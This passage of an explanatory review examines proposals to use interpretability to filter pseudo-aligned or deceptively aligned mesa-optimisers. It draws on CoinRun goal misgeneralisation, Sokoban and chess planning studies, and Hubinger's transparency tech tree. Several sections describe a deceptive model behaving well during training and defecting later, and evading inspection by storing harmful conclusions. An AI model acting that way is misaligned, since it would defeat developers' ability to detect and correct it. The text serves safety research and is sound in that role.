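# Using interpretability to predict how models will behave in new situations and to filter out misaligned mesa-optimisers during training

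## Learned goals that match in training and diverge afterwards

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Some researchers have proposed using it to filter AI models. Developers would examine a trained model's internals for signs of what goal (if any) it has learned, predict from this how it will act in new situations, and discard or retrain it if the prediction is bad. The researchers propose this because developers determine a model's goal only indirectly. Developers choose a measure of success and training data, and an automatic procedure, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs) until the outputs score well. A network can score well for more than one reason, and some of those reasons stop producing good behaviour once the inputs change.

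### Base objective and mesa-objective

Most of the vocabulary for this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as plans or actions, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends only on internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

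Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that raise a score, called the *base objective*. The resulting network is often more like a collection of well-tuned rules of thumb, but it could also be an algorithm that compares plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call this second kind of network a *mesa-optimiser* and the goal of its search the *mesa-objective* ("mesa" is their Greek counterpart to "meta", meaning below rather than above).

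Why would training build a second search inside the first? They offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, that is, its own rule for choosing actions. Gradient descent has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building an algorithm that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it runs, and must spread the remainder over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

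$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the sum peaks where $f'(x)=N$, so an extra bit of inner search is worth building until it costs $N$ bits. More varied environments therefore push more of the search inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the simplifications are questionable, and they wrote in 2019 that no system of the day produced dangerous mesa-optimisers.

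For a mesa-optimiser that plans perfectly, two lines give the relation between the objectives:

$$\theta^*=\operatorname{arg\,max}_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\operatorname{arg\,max}_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy it follows with those weights. The base objective $O_{\text{base}}$ scores only the policy, while the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects only how the model arrives at that policy. Two models that behave the same on the training data therefore get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ, and only some other bias in the training procedure, such as one towards simple solutions, can determine which model training produces.

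### Ways of being pseudo-aligned

A mesa-optimiser is *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on all inputs, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on the training data but not on all inputs it may see later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent earns the same reward there whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, only the first goal still leads it to a door. Such a maze is *out-of-distribution* because it differs from the training data in a way that matters for behaviour. More mazes with red doors would be *in-distribution*.

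*Risks from Learned Optimization* classifies pseudo-alignment by why the model's objective agrees with the base objective in training. In *proxy alignment*, the model pursues something that merely accompanies the base objective. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans floors well until it finds the soil in a potted plant. In *approximate alignment*, the model has an inexact copy of the base objective, as when a network is too small to represent a complicated reward exactly. In *suboptimality alignment*, the model behaves well because of a mistake. A robot with the goal of minimising the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room diligently if it wrongly believes that dirt vanishes when swept up, and will stop once it corrects the mistake. This makes suboptimality alignment difficult for any inspection carried out before the correction.

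*Deceptive alignment* is the form that worries them most. A deceptively aligned model represents the base objective accurately but pursues a different goal, and it behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. In their example, an agent on a three-by-three grid does its task five times, and training updates its weights only after each of the first two runs. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, it reaches B only once, because training then replaces its goal. If it goes to A in the first two runs and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times.

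Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can be deceptively aligned only if its goal extends across changes to its weights, it represents the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and it expects the threat of modification to end. A model that cares only about the current run has no reason to delay pursuing its own goal. But when these conditions hold, a deceptive model would behave well in training, just as an aligned one would.

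### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goals that match in training and diverge afterwards uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. Cobbe and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. Collecting the coin gives the only reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies, or has played for 1,000 time steps.

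In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. Each level had a coin worth 10 points next to the wall at the right-hand end. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

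Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment across 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right ran into it in 55.50 per cent. They think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at dodging monsters and lava. In one level, they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin clearly visible behind it. The figures call for some caution because several of these researchers work for or with Aligned AI, a company whose proprietary algorithm the paper advertises, and because they score levels differently from Langosco and colleagues. Langosco's team also found somewhat less goal misgeneralisation than they would expect from a policy that ignored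 the coin, so the agent may be slightly drawn to it.

None of this could have shown up in the training scores. Let $R$ be the reward for first touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for first reaching the right-hand end. On every training level the two events coincide, so any run at all, good or bad, earns the same under both. A hundred thousand such levels hold no more evidence about which goal the agent has learned than one level does, and the same goes for fresh test levels from the same generator. Armstrong and colleagues write the situation as

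$$\pi|_{\mathcal E}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal E}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal E},\qquad \pi|_{\mathcal E'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal E'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal E'}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ are the policies that maximise each reward, $\mathcal E$ is the set of training levels and $\mathcal E'$ the set with moved coins.

Changing the training data can help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Both remedies require someone to realise beforehand that the coin's position should vary. That is easy in a video game, but developers of a system that handles open-ended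 work may have no list of the accidental regularities in its training data. Interpretability is appealing because examining the model's internals might reveal which regularity it relies on.

Even "reach the end of the level" is too coarse a description of what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, both built on one shared network. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the critic had learned to associate the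 wall with reward, while the actor had learned to move right. Somebody who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The CoinRun agent may not run any search and may simply have a strong habit of going right. They measured what Hubinger and colleagues call a *behavioural objective*, the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve. Even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense. To show that the agent has a mesa-objective, researchers would have to find it in the network's internal workings.

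### Losing competence and keeping the wrong goal

With the coin moved, the agent might instead have blundered into the lava. Langosco and colleagues call that a *capability generalisation failure*, in which the model does nothing sensible on unfamiliar inputs. They reserve *goal misgeneralisation* for a model that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The filter is aimed at goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues single it out with good reason, because a competent system with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent system causes accidents.

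Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure the distinction. They generated four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid and computed the probability that each kind came from a goal-directed agent rather than from a "device" that responds only to the square in front of it. Paths to the goal in its usual place, paths to the goal in a new place, and paths to the old place after the goal had moved all scored 0.9999. Paths that wandered at random until they struck a memorised route scored 0.0674. The measure therefore detects incompetence but does not distinguish right goals from wrong ones. Inferring which goal best explains a path requires a record of behaviour in the changed environment, which would not be available to a filter that has to be applied before the model is run there. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable outside small grids.

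### What interpretability tools look at

Another reason to look past behaviour is that models with different goals can act identically in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends on the lamp. A model that maximises button presses and one that maximises light act the same way there. The delay before the reward shows that reward depends on the lamp, but a procedure that selects models only by their outputs cannot use the delay to tell the two models apart. Any difference lies in the models' *internals*, which are their weights and *activations*. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and the activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh for each input on the way to an output.

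*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the tools for reading a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Studying the network's built-in parts one at a time works poorly, because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. In a language model, these parts include single neurons and *attention heads*, units that carry information from one position in a text to another. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions or patterns across many activations that stand for something a person can name. The most popular method, sparse dictionary learning, trains a small extra network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. This loses a good deal of information. The survey cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions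 from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

To train a *probe*, the researcher first picks a concept, then gathers inputs with and without it and trains a small classifier to distinguish the two groups using the model's activations. Success shows only that the activations contain the information. A probe might well find the coin's position in the activations of a CoinRun agent that never acts on it.

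Researchers find out what a network's components cause by intervening on them. In *ablation*, they remove or neutralise a component and see how the output changes. In *patching*, they copy activations from one run into another, such as from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical aim, so naming a feature is only a first step.

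### Where the proposal came from

*Risks from Learned Optimization* already discusses selecting models by their internals. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was desirable but not feasible with the tools available in 2019. They also worried that it might require the training process to be better at finding problems than the mesa-optimiser is at hiding them.

Later that year, Evan Hubinger made a more hopeful case in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he stresses is his own interpretation of conversations with Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team. On this account, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan" (a free second shot in golf). Before deployment, they use every available tool to check what the model has learned, and if they find a dangerous proxy, they discard the model and try again. Hubinger added that this helps as long as the model is not actively deceiving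 the tools. Olah's team was measuring its progress with an auditing game, in which one researcher secretly alters a network (for example, so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles) and another has to identify the alteration by studying only the network's internals, not its errors.

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments that interpretability is useful. The list includes auditing finished models and auditing training runs. Nanda reasoned that if developers check for misalignment early and stop the runs that look bad, they can make many more attempts, which "essentially shifts the distribution of systems towards alignment". A small discussion group rated the list, and auditing finished models was the most controversial of the highly rated items. Nanda favoured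 it. He argued that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so a deceptive model with flawless outputs may still be easy to catch by inspecting its internals, whereas a tool built into training may stop working once the model is trained to satisfy it. Others in the group preferred building tools into training. They thought a model that learns it is being inspected might find ways to avoid incriminating thoughts, and that these tools could steer training away from deceptive models before a sophisticated one appears.

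Sharkey and colleagues still list predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's goals. In their view, researchers would need to get substantially better at both breaking networks into parts and describing what the parts do before they could claim that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. They think narrower claims about specific kinds of bad behaviour may be feasible with near-term methods.

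## The steps of the filter and what each requires

The filter has five steps. Developers take a candidate model, look inside it for a search process and its goal, predict what the model will do on inputs unlike its training data, compare the prediction with the behaviour they want, and then deploy, retrain or discard the model. Each step depends on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the final decision.

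| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Error that spoils the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a candidate | Training method and data | A trained model | Developers alter the model after inspecting it |
| Look for a search and its goal | Weights, and activations on available inputs | A description of what drives the model | The description names the wrong goal or misses a second mechanism |
| Predict behaviour | The description and a list of unfamiliar situations | Expected behaviour in each situation | The list omits the situations where it matters which goal the model has |
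| Compare | Expected behaviour and a statement of what developers want | A pass or a flag | The statement leaves out something developers care about |
| Decide | The pass or flag | A model to deploy, or another candidate | Retraining hides the evidence and leaves the goal in place |

### The CoinRun agent in the filter

The candidate here is an agent trained on levels where the coin always lies at the right-hand end. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) inspected one such agent in detail. They had trained it for about 2 billion time steps, and it failed only about one level in 200, so its scores gave no reason to reject it.

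They then used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers one of the network's outputs. They applied it to the critic's estimate of success and grouped the layer's activations into features. One feature responded to coins and raised the estimate. At one point the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. A developer could easily have concluded from this that the agent's goal was to get coins.

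That would have been wrong, because when other researchers ran the published model on levels with moved coins, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. (These levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.) The attribution explained the critic, which does not choose the moves, on levels where the coin was always at the end. The failure to find a search inside the agent would not have been a safe reason to pass it either, since goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

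Any such mistake carries over into the prediction step. If the agent's goal is the coin, it should go back for a coin it has passed. If its goal is the end wall, it should stop there even when it can walk through it. If it just moves right, it should do neither, which is what Langosco and colleagues observed. All three descriptions lead to the same prediction on ordinary levels, so someone has to think of asking what the agent would do if the coin were moved or the wall were passable.

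*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a way to test such a forecast, by placing the coin directly in front of the agent and checking whether it still travels to the end of the level. The standard agent does, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changes its behaviour, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin. The test requires running the agent in the changed level, so it can check a prediction but cannot replace one where a trial run would be dangerous.

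Comparing the forecast with what developers want is easy in CoinRun because the reward correctly specifies their aim. In general, checking that the model has the right goal is not enough. Langosco and colleagues mention that a mesa-optimiser could pursue the correct objective by undesirable means, as a prediction system would if it made self-fulfilling prophecies.

If the filter flags the agent, discarding it and training again in the same way would probably produce another agent that moves right, because Langosco and colleagues found the behaviour consistent across several *random seeds* (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run). This may not be true of every training method. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces an apparent preference for one shape to an arbitrary choice of the colour channel through which the agent detects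 its goal. It suggests that misgeneralised goals could also vary with the seed in frontier models.

Retraining on changed data works better in CoinRun than in a related maze game. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a small share of levels helps considerably. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Retraining can also improve an agent without fixing it. The replacement agent that Armstrong and colleagues built found the moved coin in 65.42 per cent of levels, about six points more than the standard agent, but still missed it in about a third. Developers therefore have to treat a retrained model as a new candidate and inspect it from the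 beginning.

### Coverage, reliability and cost

A *partial* tool lets researchers establish facts about part of a model, and a *comprehensive* tool lets them establish facts about all of it. A partial tool can be enough to reject a model, because developers need to find only one component that clearly pursues a bad goal. To pass a model, they need to know that it has no such component.

Hilton and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much these differ. They used the feature they had found for buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles, to edit the agent's weights by hand and blind it to them. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, with no measurable change in its other abilities. But the edit only partly blinded the agent, since the original agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels this way when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.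 Repeating the edit never blinded the agent by more than about 50 per cent without damaging other abilities, so the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The researchers worked only on the third of five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the others.

Coverage may also depend on the training data. Two researchers judged on average only 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, but about 84 per cent in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues call these results illustrative, because the judges could partly guess how many levels each agent had seen. Their "highly unproven" hypothesis is that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction roughly when the training data vary enough at that level. If it is right, the filter could miss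 pseudo-aligned models, because these go wrong along dimensions that training held constant, and their features may be hardest to read on those dimensions.

A less demanding filter would search only for a particular failure, such as deception. If networks turn out to be modular, developers might be able to argue that deception could arise in only one module and then study that module thoroughly. However, a model may not be deceptive when inspected only because of a mistake in its reasoning, and may start deceiving people once new data correct the mistake. To catch such a model, developers also need to know its goal.

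*Reliability* requires tools that work on different models, keep working under gradient descent if developers train on their results, and withstand a model that is trying to fool them. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that even without such a model, the error in current tools and *superposition* (networks storing many features in overlapping patterns) already rule out very confident conclusions. A deceptive model might also evade the tools without knowing anything about them. It could work out a harmful plan in a few moments, store the conclusion, and follow it later with no deceptive reasoning for an inspector to find.

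Developers who inspect only finished models can afford expensive tools. Inspecting more often costs more, but it may save the cost of completing bad runs. Most of the expense comes from failed candidates, because each one requires another training run. Inspection alone does not affect a model's performance, but a developer may lose performance by choosing an architecture that is easier to interpret or by rejecting the most capable candidates.

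A strict detector can wrongly reject many aligned models and still be useful, as long as developers can pay for the extra training runs. Suppose it lets no misaligned model through but rejects half of the aligned ones. Developers then need twice as many training runs on average for each model they deploy, but every model they deploy is aligned. A *false pass*, by contrast, puts a misaligned model into use, possibly with nobody aware of it until it does damage. Developers may not be willing to pay for the extra runs if most candidates are misaligned, if even aligned models rarely pass, or if a competitor is close behind.

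### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) sets out which tools would have to come before which others. He calls partial understanding *best-case transparency* and comprehensive understanding *worst-case transparency*. If $D(c)$ means that component $c$ has some property $D$, such as detecting cats, the two kinds of claim are

$$D(c_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists c\; D(c).$$

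The first claim is about one chosen component $c_0$, while the second is about the whole model. To pass a model, developers need to rule out the second claim for every dangerous property, including properties they would recognise if they saw them but have no inputs to trigger. Hubinger thinks that deception might lie in how the components interact, in which case even checking every component could miss it.

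Three of his eight levels are best-case:

1. *Inspection.* Researchers can explain most of the main parts of a trained model. He considers this the most tractable level, with scale as the chief obstacle.
2. *Training process.* They can also explain why those parts developed. His example is the discovery by Olsson and colleagues of a phase of training in which language models develop attention heads that complete repeated patterns.
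3. *Robust to training.* The tools still give correct answers when developers train on their results. If a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and developers penalise that reading, the model should stop caring about gold coins and not merely stop looking as if it does. Hubinger wrote in 2022 that progress here was essentially nonexistent.

The next three are worst-case but assume that the model is not deceptive:

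4. *Inspection.* Researchers can reliably determine whether a model contains a given structure anywhere, including an internal search.
5. *Training process.* They can follow how such structures, and the goals that go with them, develop.
6. *Robust to training.* They can train a model to have the whole-model properties they want. Hubinger sees this as the point at which solving alignment comes within reach.

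The last two drop the assumption:

7. *Training process, deceptive models.* Researchers can detect deceptive alignment even when the model tries to hide it, though they cannot necessarily remove it.
8. *Robust to training, deceptive models.* They can train the deception away.

For a merely pseudo-aligned model, a filter that only inspects and discards needs the fourth level, worst-case inspection. If developers retrain flagged models against the detector's output, they need the sixth level. They don't need the sixth level if they change the training data instead, as with the scattered coins, provided that the detector's readings never enter the training signal.

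The filter needs the seventh level to catch a deceptively aligned model. Hubinger expects this level to be harder than the sixth because a deceptive model is a smarter opponent than gradient descent, which moves in simple local steps. For instance, the model could commit to acting aligned until something very strange happens. He acknowledges that gradient descent has the advantages of more direct access to the model's internals and, usually, far more computing power.

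Developers do not know in advance whether a model is deceptive. Tools that work only on non-deceptive models might find nothing wrong with a deceptive one, and developers could not tell from the result whether the tools were adequate. Hubinger proposes *precursor checking*, in which developers look for something that must be present before deception can develop, such as planning far ahead, and use sixth-level tools to keep it out of the model. This requires a precursor that deception cannot develop without. Planning far ahead may not meet this condition, because a model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like one that plans much further.

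### Objections to the ordering

Readers of the post disputed several of the links between levels. One doubted that understanding parts of a model leads to understanding all of it, and thought full understanding needs different foundations. Researchers would first have to identify chunks of the network that interact with the rest only through some limited channel, so that they could rule out hidden influences. They would then have to connect the network's internal data structures to things in the world. The same reader expected insight into the training process to contribute little to tools that survive training.

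Another reader questioned the lack of a level for inspecting finished deceptive models. Hubinger had left it out because he suspects that nobody can understand such a model without watching it develop. The reader replied that Hubinger's argument shows that watching training is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. If the objection is right, a filter applied only to finished models might still catch deceptive ones.

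A third complaint was that the tree does not account for how models change. Researchers could perhaps reach the sixth level quickly for small image classifiers, but nobody knows how much of that progress would transfer to large language models or to whatever architecture replaces them. The discussion also included a proposal to train a helper network to imitate human interpreters and have it inspect every part of a model. One commenter doubted this would work, because the parts that matter most are probably harder to interpret than the ones people had used for demonstrations.

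### Training, validation and test

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing between methods or settings, and a test set held back for the final judgement. Interpretability can be used in the same three ways.

Developers use interpretability like a training set when they use the tools to help shape the model, for example by rewarding it when its internal reasoning matches the reasoning it gives. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a version in which developers give a model feedback on how it reached an output as well as on the output itself. One critic thought that having people read networks for this purpose would be too expensive to be practical. This approach also competes with other ways of improving training, such as better human feedback.

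Researchers can use interpretability like a validation set, to gather evidence about training methods without passing or rejecting any particular model. For example, they might study how training on human feedback affects models in general, and use the findings to choose better methods.

The filter uses interpretability mainly as a test set. Before deployment, developers find inputs on which a model seems to show a new ability, and ask whether it has learned the task or learned to produce answers that look right to people. People can't tell which by judging the answers, because convincing false answers mislead them. Developers therefore examine the computation behind the answers and retrain the model if they find deception.

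A test set loses its value if researchers keep choosing models by their scores on it, because their choices come to suit its quirks. The same can happen to a detector. If developers keep adjusting the training data until a model passes the detector, they are using it for validation. For an independent final test, they would need a second detector that played no part in those adjustments.

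## Finding an internal search process and reading its goal

Finding a search process inside a network and working out its goal are separate tasks. Suppose a chess program tries out moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the line with the best score. If somebody flips the sign of the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose. An inspector who found the search but not the scores could not tell the two versions apart. A network may also have a goal but no search, if it tracks the location of something and heads towards it without comparing plans. Researchers have made more progress on finding the search than on reading the goal, and mostly in games.

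### Changing a plan in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent they had trained for 250 million moves on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for simulating the game. Each of its three main layers keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square, and the network updates these memories three times before every move.

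Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They guessed that this agent stored its plan square by square. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These depend on the agent's later moves, so the board alone doesn't reveal them. Probes that received only the 32 numbers for one square predicted the answers far better than probes that received the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

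To check that the agent uses this information, the researchers also changed the plan. One of their experiments goes as follows:

1. They build a level where the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it takes the short path, and the probe shows arrows along it.
2. They add the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short path. At the first square of the long path, they add the vector for the direction that leads onto it. Each edit has the form

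$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the 32 numbers at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the vector that the probe uses to recognise answer $k$.

3. They run the probe again a few steps later. It now shows a plan that follows the long path. The researchers edited only one square of that path, so the agent had to work out the rest.
4. They let the agent play on. The trial counts as a success only if the agent takes the long path and solves the level.

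A second set of levels tested the same thing with a box that the agent could push to its target by a short or a long route. Each set contained 25 hand-made levels, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. As a control, the researchers used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
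| Agent's path, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the untrained control probes varied greatly from probe to probe, so their averages are rough. The trained vectors still did much better, and steered the agent towards a specific route it would not otherwise have taken.

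The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Part of it is examples in which the agent first plans a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. The plan that the probe read then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In saved copies from early in training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

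### Does the Sokoban agent have a mesa-objective?

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered another network with the same architecture and found they could read its plans without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means that the agent will move itself or a box from that square in a particular direction. Repeatedly clearing the contents of these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

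The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan. Some weights start short path segments beside boxes and targets. Others extend each segment square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along a segment, erasing it. If two routes compete for one box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights behind this competition, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level despite having trained only on 10-by-10 boards. That result would be hard to get if their account of the mechanism were badly wrong.

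Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The network does appear to generate candidate routes and choose between them. It is less clear whether it also represents an objective, as the definition requires. The researchers point to the numbers in the path channels, which act as a rough estimate of how good a move is. Targets raise these numbers and obstacles lower them, and the network generally chooses the route with the higher numbers. But the agent lost 0.1 points of reward for each step in training, and the numbers do not reflect the length of a route. The agent still prefers short routes, because a short route connects a box to a target in fewer updates and so becomes established sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

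An inspector who read only those numbers would therefore wrongly predict that distance doesn't affect what the agent does. Part of what looks like the agent's goal comes from how the search runs, and another part depends on the weights that recognise targets in the image. The weights that extend and erase paths could be identical whether the agent pushes boxes to targets or to anything of the same colour, an ambiguity like that of the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. Even an inspector who understood those weights perfectly couldn't tell from them which of the two the agent does.

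These experiments also show the limits of probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change their agent's actions by editing its planned movements. Edits to the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, and edits based on a probe 20.7 per cent. For box movements, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

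### Looking ahead in chess and verse

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built to win games, whereas the Sokoban agents were not built for practical use. The engine normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network processes each position once and assigns a probability to every legal move.

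They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Activations on the square where the player's *following* move would land were unusually important. Replacing them in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

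One attention head often carries information from that future square back to the landing square of the immediate move. Setting this link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the landing square of the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

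Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles it calls "forgotten", to see whether the look-ahead had failed there or had run normally but been overridden. It argues that learned priors, the network's general leanings towards certain moves, override the look-ahead. If so, an inspector could find the look-ahead, read the move it favours and still wrongly predict the move Leela plays.

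Rhyming couplets provide a simple test of whether a language model plans ahead. The model could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or choose it earlier and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses it earlier. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes one of their experiments as the sharpest evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for the planned word and inserted an alternative. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break before the second line, several words before the rhyme.

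Other researchers have looked for the same kind of planning in models with public weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and found information about the rhyme mainly at the last word of the first line and at the line break. Only larger models had this information at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) could steer the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line in every model it tested, but intervening at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It found weak signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested.

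*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it helps cause both a later word and the earlier words needed to lead up to it, according to the summary in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026). In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme and some of the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen still concluded that the models lacked strong *backward planning*, in which the chosen ending shapes the words that lead up to it. Some of the disagreement may come from the tools. *Planning or Improvisation?* notes that its method finds features that produce a rhyming word, so it can detect a plan only if the plan works through such features.

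A model that picks its rhyme early is planning in a modest sense. An inspector who finds the rhyme learns which word is coming, but very little about what goal the model would pursue in another task.

### Goal-directedness in language-model agents

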